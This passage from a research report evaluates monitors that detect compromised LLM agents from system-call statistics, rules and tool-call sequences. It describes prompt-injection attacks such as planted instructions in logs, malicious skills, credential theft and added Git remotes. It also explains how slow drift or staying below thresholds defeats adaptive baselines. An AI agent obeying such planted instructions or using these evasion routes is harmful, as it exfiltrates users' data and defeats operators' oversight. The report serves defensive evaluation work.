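| 0.01% | 0.1 | 87% | 98% |

The base rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate will differ between a private coding project and an assistant that reads mail from strangers. At that base rate and a detection rate of 65%, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.065%, or one false alarm per 1,540 harmless runs, for half of its alarms to be real, and none of the detectors in the experiment is near that.

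Scoring windows instead of runs makes the requirement stricter. At 35 windows per session, 1,000 sessions contain 35,000 windows. If the one attack affects two of them, the base rate is one in 17,500, and for half of the alarms to be real, the detector can raise only one false alarm in about 27,000 windows. Axelsson gives a similar example of a small Unix site with 100,000 events and two attacks a day. In his calculation, even with perfect detection, two thirds of the alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 events, and 2% would be real at one in 1,000.

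Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false. Axelsson relied on these studies because he had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. Security tools can far exceed that proportion. Ali and Case cite a system that looked for suspicious system calls while loading model files, and 84% of the models it flagged were false positives.

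An alarm could go to a slower and more expensive monitor instead of a person. A detector with CART's rates would pass on about 51 of every 1,000 runs, and 1.3% of those would be attacked, compared with 0.1% of all runs. Yan and colleagues use a similar arrangement on records from ordinary computers. A fast detector raises alerts and a group of language-model agents investigates them, at a reported cost as low as $0.06 a day. For agent monitoring, a content-blind score seems more realistic as a first filter like this than as the sole basis for stopping a session. The second monitor would still miss attacks that raised no alarm.

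### How uncertain the rates are

A false-positive rate measured over 60 runs is too uncertain for precise calculations of this kind. For CART, Chen and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0% to 13.3%. A rate of 0% is not believable, because CART raised three false alarms. If the true rate were 13.3%, 0.5% of alarms would be real, and if it were 1%, about 6% would be.

The 60 runs consist of three runs of each of 20 tasks, and a task that causes a false alarm in one run may well cause one in the other two. The runs are therefore not independent, which is part of the reason the interval is wide. Chen and colleagues treat the results for each kind of work as descriptive because they come from only five tasks.

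Even if a detector had raised no alarms in 60 harmless runs, that would have been weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. A detector with a true rate of 5% would raise no alarms in 60 independent harmless runs about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 such runs without an alarm, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

### What a fairer test of moving windows would need

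A fair test would begin by dividing several hundred harmless tasks into three groups, using the first to set the baseline, the second to set the alarm threshold, and the third to measure the false-positive rate. The division must be by task, because testing on the same harmless work used in training can hide false alarms that new work would cause. Axelsson criticised a large 1990s evaluation of intrusion detectors because its organisers varied the attacks between training and testing but apparently not the harmless background traffic. Chen and colleagues avoided this mistake by testing only on new tasks.

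The researchers would then run several scores on the same traces: counts over moving windows, a cumulative sum of their deviations, and STIDE with its original count over 20 sequences. They should also include a simple score, such as the total number of calls, to check whether the more elaborate ones add anything. They would set each score's threshold to allow the same number of false alarms per session.

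The attacks should begin at a recorded time during ordinary work, so that the researchers can measure how long detection takes and separate alarms caused by the attack from those the task would have caused anyway. The attacks should include data theft and heavy resource use as well as changes to memory. The researchers could measure how quickly the baseline becomes outdated by adding harmless runs, some after an upgrade and some after weeks of accumulated memory.

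Chen and colleagues plan to release scores and summaries but not the raw event streams, because the streams are too large, so other researchers can't simply compute window counts from those recordings. King and colleagues intend to release their whole corpus. Its 1,225 harmless sessions could in principle show a false-positive rate as low as about 0.25% if they were independent, but they are too short to show slow drift.

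### Agents with a fixed workflow

Many agents don't need such a broad baseline. For example, a company may run an agent every night to read new invoices, copy the totals into a spreadsheet and send a summary. The numbers of files it opens, programs it runs and connections it makes should be similar from night to night, much like those of the Unix services for which researchers developed these methods.

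The coding runs of Chen and colleagues are a small example of how a narrow baseline can reduce false alarms. None of the 60 harmless coding runs in their training and test data changed more than one state file, so an alarm set at two changed files would have produced no false alarms in coding. At least half of the operations runs would have set it off. The alarm would also miss any attack that changed only one file.

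Nobody seems to have published false-alarm rates for kernel statistics on agents with fixed workflows, so the advantage is plausible but unmeasured. The number of false alarms could be quite tolerable. At a false-positive rate of 1% per run, an agent that runs once a night would cause about four false alarms a year, and a company with 1,000 such agents would get about ten a night.

The behavior of an agent with a fixed workflow still varies. An invoice agent, for example, may write a script it has never needed before when an invoice arrives in an unfamiliar format. A narrow baseline also makes false alarms more likely after a model upgrade. If the new model opens five more files per session, the change may go unnoticed in a general assistant but push every run of the invoice agent over its threshold.

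### Updating the baseline

An operator who never updates the baseline will get more and more false alarms as the agent changes. Automatic updating solves this problem, but Axelsson warned that an attacker might train a self-learning detector to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary.

The cumulative sum shows how this can happen. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, it detects a lasting increase of one standard deviation after about 10 windows. Now suppose that after each window the monitor moves the baseline mean 5% of the way towards the new value. The difference between the attack and the baseline shrinks:

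| Windows since the attack began | Remaining difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 0.49 |

The baseline gradually adapts to the attack, so the difference shrinks. After 14 windows it is smaller than the allowance, and the sum starts to fall. By then the sum has risen by only about 3 on average, so it will reach 5 and raise an alarm only if chance variation pushes it higher.

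Updating the baseline by 1% per window delays the alarm by only a window or two. But the monitor then also adapts slowly to harmless changes, so an upgrade that shifts the mean by one standard deviation will raise the same alarm as the attack. No updating speed lets the monitor distinguish the upgrade from the attack, because their statistics are identical.

A patient attacker can also defeat slow updating. If activity grows by g per window, a baseline that updates by a fraction α each window lags by at most g/α. With α = 1%, growth of 0.005 standard deviations per window keeps the lag within 0.5, the size of the allowance. After 1,000 windows, or about 29 sessions, the attacker has shifted what counts as normal by five standard deviations. Sharif's longer second baseline would reveal this growth.

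Updating the baseline only from windows that look normal is a common-sense precaution, but it makes the baseline too narrow. If the data are normally distributed and the monitor discards everything more than two standard deviations from the mean, the measured standard deviation falls by 12%. With the threshold still set at two standard deviations, the share of harmless windows that raise an alarm then rises from 4.6% to about 8%, and repeated updates raise it further. The precaution also does nothing against an attacker who stays below the threshold.

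Keeping the baseline fixed until the operator deliberately replaces it is safer. After an upgrade, the operator can run a set of known tasks on trusted material in an isolated environment and build the new baseline from those runs. Yan and colleagues also assume a short attack-free period for building their profiles. However, someone has to maintain the tasks and repeat them after every significant change, for every kind of work that has its own baseline.

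The baseline also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Chen and colleagues found that an attack that also destroyed backups of the state files succeeded when the agent's own account owned the backups, but not when a separate account protected them. A compromised agent could similarly edit a baseline file owned by its own account.

Learned memory remains the hardest case. Clean test material helps little if the agent's memory already contains a poisoned note, because the note will influence the new training runs and its effects will become part of the baseline. Starting with an empty memory avoids this, but the baseline then comes from an agent that has learned nothing, which may behave quite differently from the one in daily use.

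## Moving windows compared with checks on single events

A rule on single events avoids many of the problems with baselines. An alarm for opening a private key needs no training on harmless runs and goes off at the first forbidden call. Its alerts are also easy to review. In the system of Bühler and colleagues, each alert lists the rule, the system call and the process that made the call. A high window score shows only that some counts were unusual. Windows are therefore worth using despite their false alarms only if they detect attacks that rules on single events miss.

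### Three premises

The case for windows depends on three premises:

1. Some attacks consist of steps that a rule has to permit, because ordinary work needs them too.
2. Together, these steps shift the statistics of a window.
3. The shift is larger than the variation between harmless windows.

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that can read a ticket, write a summary and send an email. A hidden instruction makes it skip the summary and email the attacker. A check on each call may miss this, because the agent is allowed to use the email tool and the address is valid. But if a rule allows the agent to email only known customers, the same check can catch the attack. Better rules on single events therefore leave fewer attacks for moving windows to detect.

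A similar attack can happen at the system-call level. Suppose an injected agent uploads 400 source files from its own project to a code-hosting site it normally uses. Every file is in the workspace and the site is on the list of allowed hosts, so no single call breaks a rule. The upload adds at least 400 `openat` calls, which shifts the moving-window counts.

But the shift may not exceed normal variation. Adding 400 `openat` calls to the median harmless session in the recordings of King and colleagues would bring its total to 1,033, while a tenth of those sessions have more than 1,832. The attacker would have to open about 7,000 extra files to exceed the count in 99% of harmless sessions. A short window would show the burst more clearly, but a harmless search through the same project would produce a similar burst.

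Other attacks fail at different points:

| Attack | Every step permitted? | Counts shift? | Shift exceeds normal variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a private key | No | Slightly | No |
| Add an attacker's server to a project's Git settings | Yes | By about one file write | No |
| Plant a false reference in an answer | Yes | Hardly at all | No |
| Upload 400 project files to an allowed site | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
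| Start thousands of programs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last attack clearly satisfies all three premises. A rule works better than a moving window for the private key, and neither is likely to catch the planted reference.

### Many weak signs or one strong sign

Simple arithmetic shows when adding up events helps. Give each event a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in harmless work, and suppose an attack raises the mean score of each of n independent events by d. The sum of the scores then rises by nd. Its standard deviation is √n, so the attack separates from harmless work by

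nd / √n = d√n

standard deviations. For d = 0.1, the separation is 1 with 100 events and 3 with 900. No single event looks unusual, but the sum does.

Now suppose the attack raises one event by 3 and leaves the other 99 normal. The sum rises by 3, but its standard deviation is 10, so the separation is only 0.3. A check on single events keeps the separation of 3 because it doesn't add the noise of the other 99.

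These separations are not directly comparable, because a check on single events has 100 chances to raise a false alarm in a window of 100 events. If both methods may raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless windows, the sum needs a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations. The check on single events needs one of 3.72, or 4.24 in a window of 900 events. For normally distributed scores, the detection rates are:

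| Effect of the attack | Sum of all scores | Largest single score |
|---|---|---|
| Raises each of 100 events by 0.1 | 9% | 1.5% |
| Raises each of 900 events by 0.1 | 75% | 1.6% |
| Raises one of 100 events by 3 | 2% | 24% |
| Raises one of 100 events by 6 | 4% | 99% |

A good rule resembles the last row. If harmless runs never open a private key, then opening one once is enough to raise an alarm, no matter how many ordinary events surround it.

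Attacks between these extremes raise some of the events. If k out of n events each rise by s, the sum separates the attack from normal activity by ks/√n, which is more than s only when k is greater than √n. As a rough guide, summing works better than checking single events only if more than 10 events rise in a window of 100, or more than 59 in an average session of 3,500. Credential theft that takes four calls is far below either number, while a loop that starts programs soon exceeds both.

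The formula d√n also assumes independence, and small correlations do a lot of damage. If every pair of events has a correlation of ρ, the separation becomes

d√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and can never exceed d/√ρ. With d = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, it is 0.71 for 100 events, 0.95 for 900, and below 1 for any number. Differences between tasks can produce such a correlation, because a task that involves a lot of searching raises the scores of many events at once. Beyond some point, a longer window only measures the task more precisely.

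An operator can run both methods, with half of the permitted false alarms for each. In this example, that reduces detection only slightly. The sum would detect 66% of the attacks that raise 900 events by 0.1, down from 75%, and the single-event check would detect 98% of those that raise one event by 6, down from 99%.

### Server rules on agent sessions

King and colleagues compared rules and counts on the same agent recordings. They used Falco's default set of about 100 rules, which Linux administrators commonly run on servers. They rewrote the rules that need only system calls for strace logs and left out those that need other data, such as records from cloud services.

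Falco normally raises an alarm when any rule matches. At least one rule matched in every session of the corpus, so this setting flagged all of the attacks and all of the harmless sessions. The match rates of individual rules show why:

| What the rule looks for | Harmless sessions | Attack sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sensitive file | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a hidden file | 99.9% | 100% |
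| Starting a shell | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Connecting to a non-standard port | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Connecting to an address reserved for documentation | 0% | 2.7% |

An unexpected shell on a web server is a good reason for an alarm, but Claude Code starts a shell whenever it runs a command. It also opens the system's list of user accounts while its libraries load, and it keeps hidden temporary files. The last two rules in the table separate some attacks from harmless work, but the documentation addresses are an artifact of the experiment.

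King and colleagues scored each session by the number of different Falco rules it matched, so that they could calculate an AUROC. On unfamiliar attack families, Falco's AUROC was 0.572, compared with 0.750 for XGBoost on the 57 kernel features. Falco's AUROC ranged from 0.42 for persistence attacks to 0.78 for resource exhaustion.

The gap of 0.178 can't be attributed to aggregation alone. Falco's developers wrote its rules for servers, while XGBoost was trained on labelled attacks against the same agent software it was tested on. The two methods' inputs also differ, since Falco's rules depend on names and the kernel features depend on counts. Falco's score is an aggregate too, because it adds up rule matches over a whole session, though it counts a rule only once even if it matches 20,000 times.

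A better baseline to compare with XGBoost would be a second classifier trained on the list of matched rules. It would quickly learn to ignore the shell rule and give more weight to the unusual ports. But the port rule alone has an AUROC of only 0.544, because the AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is 0.5 plus half the difference between its two match rates.

### Rules written for agents

Bühler and colleagues also used Falco, but they replaced the default rules with ones suited to agents. Their rules cover four kinds of action:

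- reading credentials and other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted places, or gaining extra privileges
- connecting to hosts that are not on the task's list of allowed hosts

The test attacks came from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of malicious skills. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can use for a certain kind of task. The researchers chose one attack from each of five categories: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. Each skill's instructions told the agent to run a harmful script. For the control runs, the researchers removed that instruction but left any harmful script in the folder. They ran each version five times, for a total of 50 runs.

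The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and the rules detected 14 of these attacks. The rules raised no alarm in the 25 control runs or in the seven runs where the agent was given the instruction but did not carry out the attack. A harmful script that never runs makes no system calls, so it can't trigger a rule.

All four misses were the backdoor attack. Its script added the attacker's server to the project's Git settings as a remote, a place Git can upload the code to. No call broke a rule, because the settings file is inside the workspace, where the agent is allowed to write, and the agent never uploaded anything. If the agent later uploaded the project to that server, the network rule would raise an alarm, but by then the code might already be leaving the machine.

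A moving window would probably have missed this attack too, because the attack changes only one small file. A rule that flags new Git remotes would catch it. Bühler and colleagues point out that adding a remote is harmful only in some tasks, so the operator would have to decide which tasks the rule applies to.

The result is much better than that of Falco's default rules, which shows that detection depends heavily on what the rules forbid. However, each of the 14 detected attacks included a forbidden step. The experiment therefore supports using rules against attacks with one strong sign, but apart from the backdoor, it provides no evidence about attacks made up only of permitted steps.

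The sample is also small. Even if the 32 quiet runs were independent, they would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 9%. They come from only five tasks, so the uncertainty is larger.

More varied tasks would probably cause some false alarms. In a separate experiment with 77 ordinary tasks, Bühler and colleagues recorded which hosts the agent contacted. With one model, at least one run contacted a host other than the model provider in 31 of the tasks, so the network rule would need additions to its list for about 40% of them. Two of the researchers also inspected 88 combinations of task and model in which all runs had passed their tests. In eight of these combinations, the agent had used a network service irrelevant to the task. The network rule would raise an alarm in such cases unless the service was on the list.

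Rules for agents also fail when they forbid something that agents often do for good reasons. For example, Chen and colleagues' Falco rule forbade changes to an agent's state files.

### How much the order of calls adds

Windows of counts ignore the order of events within the window. King and colleagues tested whether this loses useful information by training neural networks on the system calls themselves. All the results below are for unfamiliar attack families:

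| Model | Input | Uses order? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-call predictor | System calls | Yes | 0.517 |
| BERT | Windows of system calls | Yes, within each window | 0.553 |
| Set Transformer | System calls | No | 0.576 |
| Set Transformer | Calls with coded paths, addresses and results | No | 0.578 |
| Two standard neural networks | 57 kernel features | No | 0.629 and 0.630 |
| XGBoost | 57 kernel features | No | 0.750 |
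| BERT | Text summary with some names | No | 0.836 |

BERT is a neural network designed for text, and a Set Transformer is a neural network that treats its input as an unordered collection. The BERT model in the second row comes closest in this corpus to testing moving windows. It processes the calls window by window and combines the results into one score per session. But it learns from the order of the calls and from labelled attacks, so its low AUROC is little evidence of how well comparing counts in a window with a baseline would work.

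King and colleagues conclude that session totals contain the useful information and that order adds nothing measurable. Their results support the point about order, because the two Set Transformers, which ignore order, did at least as well as BERT on windows. The advantage of session totals is harder to interpret, because most of the gap between XGBoost and the models of raw calls could come from the type of model rather than its input. Two neural networks trained from scratch on the same 57 features as XGBoost reached only 0.63, far below XGBoost. King and colleagues attribute this mainly to the long tails of the counts, which such networks handle poorly. The standard errors for these two networks are also large, at about 0.09.

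The text summary on which BERT scored 0.836 includes the same addresses and file names that gave the fine-tuned Llama its lead, so that score does not show how well counts work alone.

In an experiment, three Qwen language models also did not benefit from the order of events. The models received the kernel evidence in several forms, without any training or examples. Their average AUROC was 0.583 with a complete chronological log, 0.592 with a list of each distinct event and its count, and 0.669, the highest, with the short summary. This doesn't prove that the order contains no information, because long logs are hard for language models to process.

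One reason may be that the order of call names is too crude. Ordinary work contains many reads followed by sends, and only the name of the file distinguishes them from a theft. The relevant events can also be hundreds of calls apart, too far apart to fit in a sequence of six calls.

### Sequences of tool calls

The order of an agent's tool calls should be more useful than the order of lower-level events such as system calls. Each tool call, such as `read_ticket` or `send_email`, is a whole step of the work, and an agent with a narrow job combines these steps in few ways. Dang uses this regularity in Praetor, a firewall that checks each tool call before it runs.

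Praetor builds its baseline from harmless runs, much as STIDE does. For each tool call, it stores the names of that call and up to three before it, along with the tool that came next. It then removes sequences with fewer than three recorded continuations. During operation, Praetor permits a call only if the baseline contains the same tool after the same four calls, or fewer near the start of a session. It blocks a call at the first mismatch, whereas STIDE counts mismatches over a longer stretch.

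In the customer-service scenario, the agent has 15 tools, but the baseline allows an average of only 1.8 of them as the next step. The method blocks an email sent directly after reading a ticket if a summary has always come between the two. It therefore detects a permitted action in the wrong place, which a check on single calls can't do.

Like STIDE, a check that compares the order of events with a baseline does not detect excessive repetition. If a harmless run in the baseline contains five web searches in a row, the check allows each search to be followed by another, so the agent can make a thousand searches without a mismatch. A count of searches over a moving window would show the increase.

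Dang compared Praetor with Aegis, a firewall that checks each tool call separately. The attacks came from Agent Security Bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In three scenarios with a fixed workflow, 2.2% of attacks succeeded against Praetor and 12.8% against Aegis. Up to 75% of attacks made up of individually valid calls got past Aegis. This is the best evidence in this report that such attacks are a problem for single-event checks.

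Praetor and Aegis, like Falco and XGBoost, differ in more than their use of history. Praetor has a profile of the agent it protects, while Aegis relies largely on general text patterns. Part of Praetor's advantage may come from this profile, which could also improve a check on single calls.

Praetor does worse when the work is less structured. On average, 5.6% of attacks succeeded across all five scenarios, which implies about 10.7% in the two scenarios outside the structured group. Praetor also caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail. Dang designed it for agents with one narrow role and expects more harmless tasks to fail if the tasks are open-ended.

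Praetor also checks the content of each call's arguments. A number must lie within 5% of the range in the baseline. A small language model turns ordinary text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and this list must be close to the average of earlier ones. Sensitive arguments such as file paths must match an earlier value exactly.

Dang used 1,000 attacks to test how much these checks contribute. Each attack was made by attaching data-theft steps to the beginning of a harmless run. The order of the tools alone ruled out 986 of them. The other 14 followed a permitted sequence, and the argument checks stopped them all. Because there were only 14 such cases, the true success rate of these attacks could still be as high as 23%. In a different test, attackers who replaced words with synonyms got past the similarity check 18% of the time.

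The spliced attacks were probably easy to recognise by their order, because a program had assembled them without regard to the agent's workflow. A careful attacker would write a ticket that leads the agent to produce the usual summary and send the usual email, but to a different recipient. The sequence of tools would then be normal, and only the check on the address could stop the attack. Dang accepts that the final check has to be exact matching of sensitive arguments, which is a check on a single event. Praetor is therefore better evidence for combining sequences with rules than for replacing rules.

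Bühler and colleagues describe TraceAegis, which arranges an agent's tool calls in a hierarchy and uses the resulting profile to detect violations. King and colleagues describe ChainWatch, which applies a hidden Markov model to tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol. The model's states correspond to six stages of an attack. Its estimate of the current stage depends on all the earlier calls, so several weak signs can add up even when other calls come between them.

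King and colleagues place ChainWatch among monitors that use the names, arguments and results of tool calls, which makes it a poor guide to content-blind detection. They also note that nobody had tested such monitors on sessions with a system-call trace, so there was no direct comparison between the tool-call and system-call layers. Each layer can miss activity that the other records. For example, a tampered tool can read and upload a secret within one ordinary tool call, which adds system calls but leaves the sequence of tools unchanged.

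### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The published comparisons change several things at once. To measure the effect of using windows, researchers would have to keep the data, features, training and false-alarm rate the same.

One way to compare the two methods is to give them the same event scores, so that they differ only in whether they add the scores up. The researchers would use harmless runs to estimate how probable an event is, given its kind, size and the time since the previous event. The event's score would be the negative logarithm of that probability, so improbable events would have high scores. The single-event detector would take the highest score in the session, and the window detector would take the highest sum over any 100 consecutive events.

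The researchers could then repeat the comparison with names included, for example by letting the probability depend on whether a file contains credentials. This would give four detectors:

| | Kinds, sizes and times | Names as well |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single event | Detector A | Detector B |
| Highest sum over 100 events | Detector C | Detector D |

Comparing A with C, and B with D, shows the effect of windows, while comparing A with B, and C with D, shows the effect of names. Falco's rules and XGBoost on kernel counts roughly correspond to B and C, which differ in both windows and names, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

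AUROC alone is not enough to compare the four detectors, as one result from King and colleagues shows. They gave Qwen3-80B both kernel and text evidence for attacks through tampered MCP servers, and it detected 73% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 7.3%. When they limited the false-positive rate to 5%, it detected only 0.7%, because many sessions had the same score and no threshold could separate them. A fixed rule has a similar problem, since it usually has only one false-positive rate. Researchers comparing a moving window with a fixed rule should set the window's threshold so that both have the same false-positive rate.

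Researchers should also report results separately for each kind of attack, because an average would depend mostly on which attacks they included. By the arithmetic above, checks on single events should do better on credential theft, and windows should do better on resource exhaustion, which consists of thousands of ordinary events. If windows did no better even on resource exhaustion, there would be little reason to use them.

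## What the statistics cannot tell without knowing the task

Two users give copies of the same agent the same server log. The first asks for a summary and for a copy of the log to be posted on a public file-sharing site for a colleague. The second asks only for the summary, but an attacker has planted a line in the log that tells AI agents to post the file on that site, and the second agent obeys it. Both agents summarise the log and post it on the same site, so statistics of their actions can't show which one was compromised.

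Suppose two agents each open the log, read it, connect to the site and send the file, with the same timing and message sizes, and differ only in what the user wanted. Their traces T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> are then equal, so any score f computed from them gives f(T<sub>1</sub>) = f(T<sub>2</sub>), whether f is a z-score, a cumulative sum or a large neural network. Adding file names, addresses or the contents of the log doesn't help, because these are the same too.

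If a harmless upload and a malicious one go to the same site and leave the same trace, a detector has to give them the same score. That score might be high, for example because most uploads to the site are malicious. If a group of attacks produces the same mix of traces as harmless work, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless runs also flags 1% of those attacks, however much data the detector was trained on.

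The broader an agent's job, the more often an attack leaves the same trace as a legitimate task. Almost any short trace from a general assistant, including one that shows a log being uploaded, could result from a plausible request. An agent that only copies invoice totals into a spreadsheet has no reason to upload a log, so the same upload would stand out.

### The overlap condition

Chen and colleagues state the problem formally for changes to an agent's own state files. For a state file R, let A(R) be the operations that an attacker can make the agent perform, and L(R) the legitimate ones. As before, π(x) is the part of operation x that the detector receives. The two sets overlap for this detector if

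there are an a in A(R) and an ℓ in L(R) with π(a) = π(ℓ).

A single matching pair satisfies the condition, so the condition shows that the detector can't get every case right, but not how many it will get wrong. Chen and colleagues don't claim that every attack on a state file has a legitimate match.

Access controls have the same problem. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of changing an agent's memory file, including overwriting, deleting and replacing it. Three kernel mechanisms (a flag that makes a file unchangeable and the access-control systems AppArmor and Landlock) each blocked all six. They also blocked an update that the operator had approved, because it came from the same account and changed the same file.

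The condition applies only to the inputs a given detector receives. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the detector receives only the current operation's account, file, kind and details such as size. A detector that also receives earlier or later events has a different π and may be able to tell the pair apart. For example, if the planted line also made the second agent delete the log after posting it, a window covering both actions would differ from the first agent's.

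Even a longer trace from an attack can match one from a harmless task. A user might well ask an agent to upload a log and then delete the local copy. Such coincidences become rarer as the trace gets longer, if the extra events are related to the attack. Adding a thousand events from an ordinary compilation doesn't make the upload any easier to judge.

An operator can also remove the overlap by changing how the agent works. Chen and colleagues suggest sending all changes to state files through a trusted program, or allowing them only during a separate update phase. A kernel-level monitor could then distinguish a write made at any other time without examining its content. They did not test either design, and an injected instruction could presumably still cause a false note to be saved during the update phase.

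### Twenty-one matched pairs

Chen and colleagues also checked whether more detailed records would separate attacks from ordinary updates. They took 21 runs in which planted content ended up in a state file and matched each with a clean run of the same task. They then used the kernel records to reconstruct which process changed each file and whether it had first read the file that supplied the content.

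| What the records establish | Attacked runs | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Which state file changed | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| That one of the agent's processes changed it | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| That the source material was in a local file | 13 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| If so, a link from reading that file to the change | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

In the other eight pairs, the material arrived in a user message or over the network, so there was no file to link to the change.

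An alarm that relied on this link would flag 12 of the attacked runs and 13 of the clean ones. After an incident, an investigator could still use the records to find the altered file and the process responsible, but the records don't establish whether the change was wanted.

The pairs are a deliberately hard test because both runs in a pair have the same task and much the same reason to write. They don't show how often attacks resemble ordinary work in general. The comparison also covers only these yes-or-no properties, so the two groups might have differed in the number of events or the size of the writes.

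### Where twelve kinds of attack leave evidence

An agent's application log contains some of what the kernel trace lacks. King and colleagues collected both for every session in their corpus. Their application logs contain the user's prompt, the list of tools offered to the agent, and the transcript of its messages, tool calls and results.

They trained or prompted ten detectors with application evidence, kernel evidence or both. The table gives the average AUROC of the ten detectors for each kind of attack, when examples of the same kind were available for training:

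| Attack | Attack sessions | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a shell command supplied by the attacker | 264 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Reading credentials directly | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Copying credentials into a log | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Redirecting network traffic | 37 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| Instructions in tool descriptions | 113 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
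| Planted references in retrieved text | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulated preferences | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Writing what the attacker dictates | 162 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Loops that exhaust resources | 109 | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Poisoned audit logs | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Preparing a later stage | 24 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| Changes to a tool's declared inputs | 85 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |

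The clearest contrast is between copying credentials into a log and planting references. In the first attack, a tampered tool can read the credentials and write them to the log while returning its normal result to the agent, so neither step appears in the transcript. Application evidence is therefore only slightly better than guessing, at 0.586, but the extra file operations raise the kernel result to 0.976.

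A planted reference changes the agent's answer but hardly changes its system calls. The agent retrieves a document, as it would have done anyway, and then cites a source that the attacker chose. Detection therefore reaches 0.906 with application evidence but only 0.703 with kernel evidence. Even 0.703 may overstate how useful the kernel trace is in practice, because the detectors had trained on similar attacks and could have learned incidental features of the test set-ups.

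An agent that an attacker has steered towards one option still produces a normal-looking transcript and makes normal system calls, so manipulated preferences were hard to detect from either one alone. Using both raised the AUROC from about 0.70 to 0.834.

This improvement is larger than expected from adding two weak signals. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, combining them would give an AUROC of about 0.76. The rest of the improvement may come from mismatches between the layers, such as file activity that the transcript doesn't account for, but with only 29 such attack sessions, it may also be chance.

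These results do not cleanly compare understanding with counting, because the two groups of detectors receive different inputs. Four of the ten detectors receive 29 numbers about the structure of the application text instead of the text itself. The numbers cover the prompt, the tool descriptions and the course of the tool calls. The other six detectors are language models that receive a text version. The kernel results have a similar problem, because the language models also received network addresses and the names of temporary files.

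XGBoost is one of the four detectors that use only numbers. On unfamiliar attack families, its AUROC rose from 0.750 with kernel features alone to 0.850 when features describing the structure of the application log were added. An operator who is not allowed to inspect the log's text could therefore still use numbers from the log to improve a kernel score.

### Structure and content in tool calls

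*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares structure and content more directly. Its main dataset has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attack sessions, drawn from 80 tasks. The attacks change a tool's input, its output, or both. For example, an attacker may replace a file path in a request, or change the result of a safety check from "true" to "false", which makes the response one character longer and reverses its meaning.

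The structural version of the detector used the name of each tool, the length of its response and a number derived from its arguments. The content version used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, for the arguments and responses. Both versions used the same type of neural network, which also received the order of the calls and the links between them. On tasks absent from training, the structural version had an AUROC of 0.640 and the content version 0.917. XGBoost reached 0.975 with the embeddings.

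The structural version scored much higher, with an AUROC of 0.898, when Zavrak divided the sessions at random, because sessions from the same task then appeared in both training and testing. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can do well by learning which tasks the attack sessions came from. The random division also helped the content features, but less.

Some of the gap between structure and content comes from the choice of attacks. Attacks that mainly rewrite text will be easier to detect from text, and a dataset full of resource-exhaustion attacks might have favoured structure. The content version may also have partly relied on one language model's writing style, because every attack session used the same model while the harmless sessions came from eight. Zavrak checked that the structural features couldn't identify this model. A test using only this model's sessions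 would rule out the problem for content too, but the dataset contains too few harmless sessions from it.

Content features are useful, but they don't guarantee accurate detection. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.784 with content features and flagged 21% of the harmless sessions.

The weakest result on the main dataset was for attacks that changed only requests. In one test, the neural network with content features found 37% of these, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both requests and responses. If an attacker replaces one valid file path with another, the two requests mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings are similar. Detecting the attack requires knowing which file the user meant.

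None of these features come from the kernel, so the 0.640 figure is not an estimate for system-call counts. A tampered tool that opens extra files would change the kernel trace even if its name and response length stayed the same.

### Linking the model's text to system calls

A monitor with access to the request must still work out which system calls belong to that request. Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight does this without changing the agent's code. Messages between the agent and the language model are encrypted on the network, but they pass unencrypted through two functions of the encryption library, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to these functions to copy the text and uses other eBPF programs to record kernel events.

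It then links the text to the events in three ways:

- **Process tree:** the event comes from the agent or one of its descendants.
- **Time:** the event follows a response from the model within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

In the log example, the model's response would contain a command to upload the file. Shortly afterwards, the agent would start a child process with the same file name and address among its arguments. The two uploads would still produce the same system calls, but the linked records would also contain the two different requests.

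A second language model checks whether the actions in the linked record fit the request. When an agent building a C project was attacked, AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37. The second model gave the session a high attack score because sending out the list of user accounts was inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. This demonstrates the mechanism convincingly, but only for a single attack, and Zheng and colleagues give no detection rate or false-positive rate.

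Events are also harder to link when an agent works on several things at once. *AgentTracer* (2026) points out that an injected agent may alternate between the user's task and the attacker's, and that the malicious tool calls may have no explicit connection to each other. It therefore groups calls by whether the result of one led the agent to make another. A moving window of system calls has no such grouping, so its statistics combine the attacker's events with the user's.

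### How semantic monitors fail

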